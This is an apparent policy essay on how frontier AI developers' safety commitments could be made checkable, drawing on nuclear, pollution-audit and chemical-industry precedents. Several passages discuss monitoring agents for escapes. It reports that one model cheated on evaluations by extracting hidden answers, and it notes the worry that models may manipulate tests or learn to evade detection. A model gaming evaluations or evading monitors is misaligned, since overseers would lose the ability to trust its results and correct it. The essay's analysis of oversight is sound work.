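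Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added a practical reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which was that the strongest security the industry might need was not yet achievable. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although it could easily give readers the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on his post objected that an earlier description of such policies included a promise to delay "if needed", and that it would be odd to read this as "unless others are not delaying".

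Williams and Freund set out the critics' case. Anthropic's old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. A report that admits to an unacceptable risk but defends the release won't have the same effect. Anthropic had also failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding, so they have less reason to trust its new promises. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken theirs too.

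In return, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally. But it sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund were still mildly in favour, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

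They are probably right that an open-ended promise to stop alone would have failed. But the argument about competitors is much weaker for a short pause, and OpenAI's two weeks in August suggest that a leading developer can withstand one. Anthropic could have kept a duty to pause for, say, 30 days after crossing a threshold and to publish its reasons before resuming. This would have delayed Anthropic somewhat but left it among the leading developers, and it would have given governments and rivals a chance to respond. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause under the new policy, but it is no longer obliged to.

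### Would "we will if they will" have held better?

Anthropic had already made a joint promise by signing the Seoul commitments. That did not prevent the change in February, because the commitments let each signatory set its own thresholds and revise its approach. So a joint promise isn't necessarily harder to drop than a separate one.

Under a conditional joint commitment, each company promises to follow a rule as long as enough of the others do. Such a commitment would have answered Anthropic's main objection, because no company would have to stop alone. But the wording has to specify how the duty begins, because if two companies each promise to follow the rule only if the other does, both can keep their promises by doing nothing.

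Some American states have solved this problem in an agreement to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. A state can join at any time, but the agreement takes effect only when its members together hold a majority of the electors, so early joiners don't have to act alone. AI developers could similarly agree that a rule takes effect on a set date once a certain number of named companies have signed.

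Whether a conditional duty applies depends heavily on how many companies must meet its condition. Anthropic now has such a duty: if all competitors with comparable models can show strong safeguards, it will match them or delay. If it has five such competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of qualifying, the chance that all five do is only 33%, but the chance that at least four do is 74%. A rule that requires all five would usually not apply, while a rule that requires four usually would, but it leaves room for one free rider. The companies could accept a free rider that was far behind, but probably not one that was in the lead.

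Anthropic's present wording leaves a gap in the most likely situation, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors. It promises to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but it does not promise to hold back a model while it does so.

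The companies also need a way to know whether the condition holds. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgement. A company that judges its rivals' conduct itself can drop its promise because of a rumour. A joint text could require an outside body to confirm the breach, and then a notice period before any other company may stop complying. The notice period would give the company in breach time to correct its conduct and the others time to prepare.

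With these provisions, a conditional commitment would probably have held better than Anthropic's footnote if it had taken effect. It probably wouldn't have in early 2026, when Anthropic did not think its competitors would match its strictest safeguards. It also couldn't have enabled companies to reach a level of security that was beyond them. The companies would therefore have needed some duties that applied from the day they signed, such as publishing risk reports, so that they couldn't use waiting for others as an excuse to do nothing.

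### What the White House accord leaves undefined

The accord of September 2026 has no condition of this kind. Each of the six companies accepts the same steps whatever the others do. They could agree to this partly because the steps are so loosely worded, as the passages in The Western Journal show:

- **Internal controls:** Companies will monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". They set no threshold for dangerous abilities and don't say what would make them stop training.
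- **An internal checking team:** The team will make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The companies call it "empowered", but they don't say whether it can halt a training run or whom it answers to.
- **An outside auditor:** The auditor will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". This means as the company intended, so weak controls that work as designed would pass. The clause also doesn't say how often the auditor visits or what access it gets.
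- **A board committee:** Independent directors will receive reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems, but they have no deadline.
- **Regular meetings:** The companies will meet to establish standards and best practices. They don't say when, who chairs, how they vote or whether anyone must adopt the result.

Sanger describes the third step as a stronger commitment, to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle. In the quoted clause, the companies promise only an independent assessment, although Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mark Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start".

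The follow-up in November was mainly separate work on company procedures. Early that month, advisers at the accounting firm EY recommended more active oversight by boards (Smith, Link and colleagues, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, 2026). Then OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to use by employees to public release. OpenAI also said it believes the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. Whether a model had such access is much easier to check than whether controls are "robust".

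These procedures partly overlap with the accord's internal controls and board committee, but OpenAI presents them as a response to the Hugging Face incident. They also leave some discretion, since OpenAI's internal safety group and board committee "may" review its decisions. And because they bind only OpenAI, they cannot replace the common standards that the six companies promised to work on together.

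### Turning a vague clause into one that outsiders can check

The promise that models won't hack other systems is a good candidate for redrafting. It is a very strict outcome rule, since a single intrusion breaks it. But it doesn't specify how quickly a company must notice an intrusion or what it must do next, and outsiders may learn of a breach only if the company discloses it.

OpenAI's procedures from August offer a starting point. Its monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A common clause could build on this, with the other numbers here as suggestions:

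> From April 1, 2027, each signatory will monitor every training run, test and internal use in which a frontier model can run code or use tools. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a security boundary, the signatory will alert its security team within 30 minutes. The team will stop the activity unless it establishes within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Each quarter, an outside evaluator will stage 20 simulated escapes without warning, and the signatory must detect and stop at least 19 within these time limits. The chief security officer is responsible for compliance and will send the results to the board committee and the other signatories within 15 days of the end of the quarter.

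The simulated escapes are meant to stop a company from meeting the time limits by making its monitoring less sensitive, so that it raises fewer alerts. A system that catches only 80% of escapes has about a 7% chance of catching at least 19 out of 20, while one that catches 99% passes about 98% of the time. The test therefore separates good monitoring from mediocre fairly well, although a mediocre system would occasionally pass by luck.

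The clause would still miss some dangers. Simulated escapes may be easier to spot than real ones, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A fast agent could also do a lot of damage in an hour. The signatories would have to shorten the limits and make the simulations harder as models improve, which is another reason to make tightening a rule easier than loosening it.

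## Checking what companies do

The value of any check depends on who carries it out, who pays for it, what the checker can see and who hears the result. For example, a company that could choose who staged its simulated escapes might choose someone who staged easy ones. The best-known industry to have built its own system of checks is American nuclear power. Plant operators inspect one another's plants, and their chief executives see how every plant ranks.

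### How American reactor operators came to inspect one another

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The staff there noticed in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew in Pennsylvania.

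A presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and in December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They also had a shared reputation to protect, which another accident could ruin. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this predicament and judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the same motive in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* and calls INPO unique because the companies oversee it yet gave it ample authority to pressure any one of them.

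About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly 20 people to a plant for two weeks. Some are its own staff and some work for other operators. They watch the control room, follow maintenance crews, interview workers and compare what they see with written performance objectives that the industry helped develop. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The staff from other operators also take home good ideas they saw at the plant.

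The grades are kept from the public but shared among the chief executives, who care about one another's opinion. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, they meet in a closed session at a yearly conference and see the plants ranked from best to worst. An executive at the bottom can't easily dismiss the ranking as the work of people who don't understand reactors.

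Embarrassment does not always make a company change, as Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, showed. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the chief executive and the president left in 1988. The private inspectors had seen the problem early, but no one acted on it until the regulator used its power.

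Insurance gives nuclear operators a financial reason to take INPO's grades seriously. Federal rules require operators to insure their plants against accident damage, and most buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own together. It expects its members to belong to INPO and takes their grades into account when it sets premiums. An insurer has good reason to check how carefully a company operates, because cover by itself makes the company less careful and the insurer pays for the resulting damage.

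Trout thinks something similar could work for AI. He thinks the best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer that covered only catastrophes, ideally owned by the few leading developers. He doubts that it would form unless a law required the cover. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which has an interest in such a law but did not fund his study.

### How much credit INPO deserves

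American reactors have become far more reliable since 1979. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and have usually produced around 90% or more since then. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules on training, equipment and inspection in the same years. Output rose much faster in INPO's second decade than in its first, which could mean that operators took time to absorb its lessons or that something else caused the faster growth.

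One later improvement came from selling plants into competitive markets, often to companies that ran several. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, found that these sales raised the plants' operating performance by about 10%. The plants that weren't sold also belonged to INPO, so membership can't explain the difference.

A plant can also run reliably without being safe. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had continued for years despite visits from INPO's teams and the NRC's inspectors.

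INPO probably helped, above all by making operators learn from one another's mistakes. But nuclear operators had advantages that AI developers lack. Most electricity companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so an operator could show its methods to a visitor from another state without losing customers, whereas frontier AI developers compete on their methods. Reactors also change slowly enough for a visit every two years. An AI developer could train and replace several models between visits, and cooperation between rivals may not survive if cheating takes that long to detect.

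Even INPO has trouble reaching newcomers. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) reports that some new reactor companies have joined its supplier programme, but INPO has had little contact with others, many of them developers of very small reactors.

### The model abroad, before and after Fukushima

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 persuaded nuclear operators elsewhere that an accident at any plant could harm them all. In May 1989, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow, with regional centres there and in Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo. WANO got Soviet and Western operators to exchange accident reports and visit one another's plants before the Cold War was over, which was a considerable achievement.

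But WANO copied the inspections without most of the pressures that made them effective. In its early years, its teams visited a plant only when the operator invited them. No regulator had authority over all the members, and no common insurer charged more for a poor result. Many members were state companies whose managers had little reason to fear a foreign executive's disapproval. WANO's four centres also differed in how demanding they were.

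The Tokyo Electric Power Company was a member. In 2008, its engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was protected against waves of less than 6 metres. The company asked for further study instead of raising its defences. On March 11, 2011, a wave about 14 metres high knocked out the emergency power supply, and three reactors melted down.

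More frequent visits of the same kind would probably not have prevented this. WANO's reviewers concentrated on how well the staff ran a plant and largely took its design for granted, so a well-run plant with a low sea wall could have impressed them. Later that year, the members agreed that WANO would review every plant at least every four years and would also cover emergency planning, severe accidents and aspects of design. Japanese operators set up a national institute modelled on the American one in 2012.

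The same gap exists in AI, where Anthropic's yearly outside review and the White House accord's audits cover only whether a company follows its own plan. At least some of these reviewers and auditors need to be allowed to question the plan itself.

### Four kinds of checker

Besides its peers, a company's own staff, an auditor it pays or a government can check what it does. Each has different access to the company and a different reason to misjudge it.

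| Checker | Strength | Weakness | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Can see everything, at once | Decides what to leave out | Developers' published risk reports |
| Peers | Know the technology and the usual shortcuts | May go easy on a company that will inspect them next, or try to harm a rival | OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models |
| An auditor whom the company pays | Can work full time and build up experience | Wants to keep the client | Auditors under the White House accord |
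| Government testers | Don't need the company's fees, and may know state secrets about weapons | May lack staff, legal powers or political support | UK AI Security Institute |

AI developers have tried peer review only on a small scale. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in August 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* shows that the two later discussed doing more. Such tests are easiest with models already on sale, because a rival can examine those without learning much about how they work. Reviews like INPO's would be harder because they examine a company's internal operations, which AI developers least want competitors to see.

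Paid auditors avoid that problem, and the White House accord relies on them. Their weakness has also received the best experimental test.

### Why a paid auditor goes easy on the client

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 100 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years. An honest, critical report raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points, so it costs the auditor 250 on average. A false report would cost 2,000 in fines and lost business if it were exposed. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the false report costs 100 on average, so the auditor does better by lying.

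There are two obvious remedies. One is to have a second team recheck enough of the work to raise the chance of exposure to 20%. A false report then costs the auditor 400 on average, so the auditor is better off reporting honestly. The other is to prevent the client from dismissing the auditor, so that an honest report no longer costs the auditor anything.

Audits can be too lenient even when auditors are honest. An auditor who works closely with a client may come to see doubtful cases the client's way. Companies also shop around, so lenient audit firms win business from strict ones, even if no individual auditor becomes more lenient.

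### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested both remedies together in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, a court order had required the state's dirtier factories to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

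The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random half, 233 plants, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
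- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end, the engineers made surprise visits to some of those plants too, so the researchers could check the audit reports against actual conditions in both groups.

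Under the old system, the auditors' reports were often false. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly passed about 29% of readings.

The new rules cut that to about 5%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the rules didn't simply attract more honest people. Pollution at those plants also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

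Duflo and colleagues changed all the rules at once, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the rules depend on one another. Without rechecking, auditors could take the higher pay without doing better audits, and rechecking would do less if plants could still hire auditors known to be lenient. Some dishonesty also remained, since auditors still reported too many smoke readings just below the limit.

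Honest reports mattered to the plants because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. A truthful audit of an AI developer would have less effect if nobody could act on it.

AI companies could copy most of the design cheaply. The signatories of the White House accord could pay into a common fund, let an independent body assign the auditors and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. If an auditor falsified ten results and the second team chose tests at random, the team would have about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the falsified tests.

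Choosing auditors at random and checking their results would both be harder for AI than in Gujarat. Dozens of certified firms wanted the work there, while only a few organisations can examine a frontier model, so a random draw would have few names in it. Checking results would be harder because two competent teams can disagree about what an AI model is able to do, whereas the engineers in Gujarat could measure smoke with the same instruments as the auditors.

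### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to INPO. Its four founders have since admitted Amazon and Meta, which makes six members. xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord but don't belong to the Forum. In October 2023 the founders appointed Chris Meserole, a researcher from the Brookings Institution, as its first executive director.

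In March 2025, the members signed an agreement to exchange safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds:

- **Weaknesses:** for example, a way of wording a request that gets round a model's safeguards.
- **Threats:** signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with a model.
- **Worrying abilities:** such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

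Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for instance to improve tests or plan for incidents. The Forum also wants this sharing to be separate from reporting to the authorities, because companies will hold back if warning a competitor can trigger a legal duty to report. The separation makes sense for near misses, such as the one in Ohio that the crew at Three Mile Island needed to be warned about, because companies would otherwise have little reason to mention them.

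According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared information about security flaws, collections of techniques for bypassing safeguards, and safety procedures. The Forum reports that this led to real improvements at member companies, and it plans to include other frontier developers. But neither account gives the number of warnings exchanged, any specific flaw that a member fixed, or the number of staff who run the exchange. Outsiders can verify only that the agreement exists and which companies belong to it.

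INPO also keeps its grades from the public, so secrecy alone isn't the problem. The larger difference is that INPO visits its members to inspect them. The Forum's agreement covers what members choose to tell one another about dangers, but it doesn't assign anyone to visit a member and check whether it follows its own safety framework. A useful next step would be a closed session like INPO's, where chief executives see one another's results on the same few tests, such as how quickly each company's monitoring caught a simulated escape.

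### What outside testers get to see

Government institutes and non-profits do most of the outside checking of frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models, in some cases before release. It can draw on government knowledge of weapons and hacking that a private tester doesn't have. But developers give it access voluntarily, so it has to stay on reasonable terms with them.

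METR, the non-profit that listed the companies' safety frameworks, has worked with most of the leading American developers. It is funded by donations and, according to its *Updates*, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. The UK institute both works with METR and funds it, so the two aren't entirely separate sources of evidence.

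Even testers that don't need a company's money depend on its permission. When METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the finished model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account before it was published. METR reported that it changed no conclusions at their request and that both sides understood the review to be about trade secrets. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

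The same evaluation shows how much a lenient tester could change the result. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested that way, for example by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR published both estimates and called neither robust, but an auditor who wanted to please a client could have published only the convenient one.

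METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such open cheating. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Anyone checking this would need to see how the company trained and monitored the model, because testing the finished model could not settle the question.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, little information and little time, which makes their results less reliable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

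Outside researchers on short stays inside the companies have already found flaws that the companies' own staff had presumably had much longer to find. In March 2026, a METR employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, did the same at OpenAI and published the results in October.

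The September 2026 promise to let evaluators work inside the companies led to an argument over who would control the evaluators' reports. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed their independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential details, not approve whole reports.

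The companies' fear of leaks is at least partly justified. An evaluator who works at one developer and then at a competitor could unintentionally carry secrets between them. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture (the internal design of a model) stay off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

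Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio, on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps this control over new evaluators while the two sides get to know each other. That is understandable, but it means that an evaluator gains the freedom to publish by satisfying the company it evaluates, which is a mild form of the problem in Gujarat.

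UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, though doing so would do some harm to its reputation. A joint agreement could fix that by requiring a company to get the other signatories' consent before dismissing an evaluator.

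### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

That inquiry was already a compromise. OpenAI let METR employees and a Redwood researcher contracted to METR work in its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak had worried that METR wouldn't get enough access, while a senior colleague wanted to protect the company's intellectual property. A reader of the published report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected in a comment that it couldn't count as independent because OpenAI could redact it.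 Even so, the report showed the public how serious the incident had been.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. On September 1, a news site reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused. The company began looking for a leak, and its investigators asked to see the researchers' messages to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on the inquiry. Some had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies being the source.

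OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it described a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved using the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI also repeated its commitment to bring in outside assessors.

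The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal that companies avoid designs which hide a model's reasoning, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says she was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, using access that she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem. Korbak and Balesni believe the real reason they were fired was their work on safety.

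Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, perhaps for good legal reasons, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. But the damage to outside checking is the same whoever is right. Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them, so evaluators working inside the company will learn less.

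The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a pretext to drop outside evaluators. It hadn't done so by late October, when it announced the results of METR and Redwood's test, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that statements of support are easy to make and that clear rules on contact with outsiders would be an early test of whether OpenAI means them. The researchers had asked for such rules in their letter to the company.

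Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to having them. It encourages employees to share information with METR's team and lists what they must withhold. But that list includes model architecture, and the dispute at OpenAI began with a fear that new architectures would hide what a model is thinking. An evaluator doesn't need the full design to address that fear. The companies could let one vetted person inspect it and publish only whether people can still read the model's reasoning as well as they could in the previous version.

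## Rewarding compliance and punishing breaches

An evaluator who finds that a company has broken a rule can report it, but the company has little reason to fix the problem unless it would be worse off ignoring it. For more than a decade, the American chemical industry ran a large self-governance programme with almost no penalties. The government was collecting pollution data from both members and non-members during that time, so researchers could later work out what the programme had changed.

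### Responsible Care

In the early 1980s, Dow's Canadian subsidiary found that people within six kilometres of a Dow plant had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the chemical industry as a whole (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). After the Bhopal disaster in 1984, the Canadian producers' association required every member to commit to a one-page statement of principles called Responsible Care.

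American companies had the same problem. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its own version of Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the country's chemicals.

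*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which activities companies should carry out but not what results they should achieve. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. A company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

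Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report, which no outsider had to check. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had not expelled anyone for falling short.

Such a programme could attract companies with poor records (adverse selection), and members could adopt its rules on paper without changing what they do (symbolic compliance). After an accident, a member could cite the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had.

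### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions reported by factories. Their sample covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how small a spill triggers emergency rules, because the database covers both chemical weapons and food colouring, and a simple total of pounds emitted would have been misleading. The limit is one pound for highly toxic substances such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and measured how far each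 plant was above or below that level.

The firms that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than the others, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more than similar firms, as adverse selection would predict, but they may only have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

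The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that the programme had not caused. Members improved more slowly than non-members in King and Lenox's main model, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in a second model with fixed effects.

The fixed-effects model gives each firm or plant its own baseline, which removes lasting differences between them, such as an unusually dirty production process. But firms that belonged throughout the study provide no before-and-after comparison, so the estimated effect of membership depends only on the few firms that joined or left. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, though they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

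In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't. The programme would look less effective than it is if firms joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, and more effective if firms that were going to cut pollution anyway joined for the publicity.

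Their solution was to predict a plant's membership partly from the circumstances of its owner's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then costs Dow less, so all its plants are more likely to be in the programme, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. If plants like the Louisiana one pollute less than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join, the programme is probably the reason. The method assumes that cleaner techniques don't spread from New Jersey to Louisiana, and it overstates the programme's effect if they do.

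In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants polluted 15.9% more on average than comparable plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back almost four years. One plausible explanation is that membership reduced pressure from campaigners and regulators, so managers made less effort.

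The two studies disagree about whether the programme did harm, but neither found that it reduced members' pollution.

### What outside certification changed

The Canadian association introduced outside verification in 1994 and asked one member to leave for not consulting the public as the rules required. By 1999, members had cut their emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% from the 1992 level while producing more. Moffet and colleagues don't attribute the whole cut to Responsible Care, because the government had also required companies to report emissions, set legal limits for some chemicals and sponsored another voluntary scheme. Nearly all Canadian chemical manufacturers belonged to the association, so there were few non-members to compare them with.

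The American association tightened its programme more slowly. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and began disclosing the names of laggards to a board committee. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), reports that some firms apparently resigned under the pressure. By July 2000, about half of the members had volunteered for an outside review. The reviewers checked, for instance, whether a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. Managers from the chemical industry sat on the review team, and each company decided who could see its report.

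In 2002 the programme's vice president, Terry Yosie, responded to Lenox's criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said a modern management system had replaced the old codes and members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, Responsible Care as a whole required outside certification.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found that compulsory certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. A preliminary analysis by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found a decline, so the result seems to depend on the statistical method. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna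 and Vidovic) also found no significant average effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Accidents are rare, however, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

These results suggest that adding an auditor may not repair a weak regime. Perhaps certification changed little because a company can have an excellent management system and still choose modest goals. The audits in Gujarat did reduce pollution, but they measured the pollution itself, and the regulator that received the results could cut off a factory's electricity.

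The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. It gives no figures for non-members, so readers can't tell whether the programme contributed to the fall.

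### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose membership of a regime earns a company 10 a year in orders and goodwill, and following the rules costs it c a year. The company gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before. If it always complies, its membership is worth (10 − c)/(1 − 0.9), or 100 − 10c.

A cheat saves c, but each year the checkers catch it with probability q, and from then on it earns nothing. The value of cheating, V, is this year's 10 plus the discounted value of carrying on if it escapes:

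V = 10 + 0.9(1 − q)V, so V = 10/(0.1 + 0.9q)

If the checkers catch 10% of cheats each year, V is about 52.6, and a company does better by complying as long as c is below about 4.7. If they catch 50%, V falls to about 18.2 and the limit on c rises to about 8.2. The table compares permanent expulsion with a one-year suspension, after which the company can return and cheat again.
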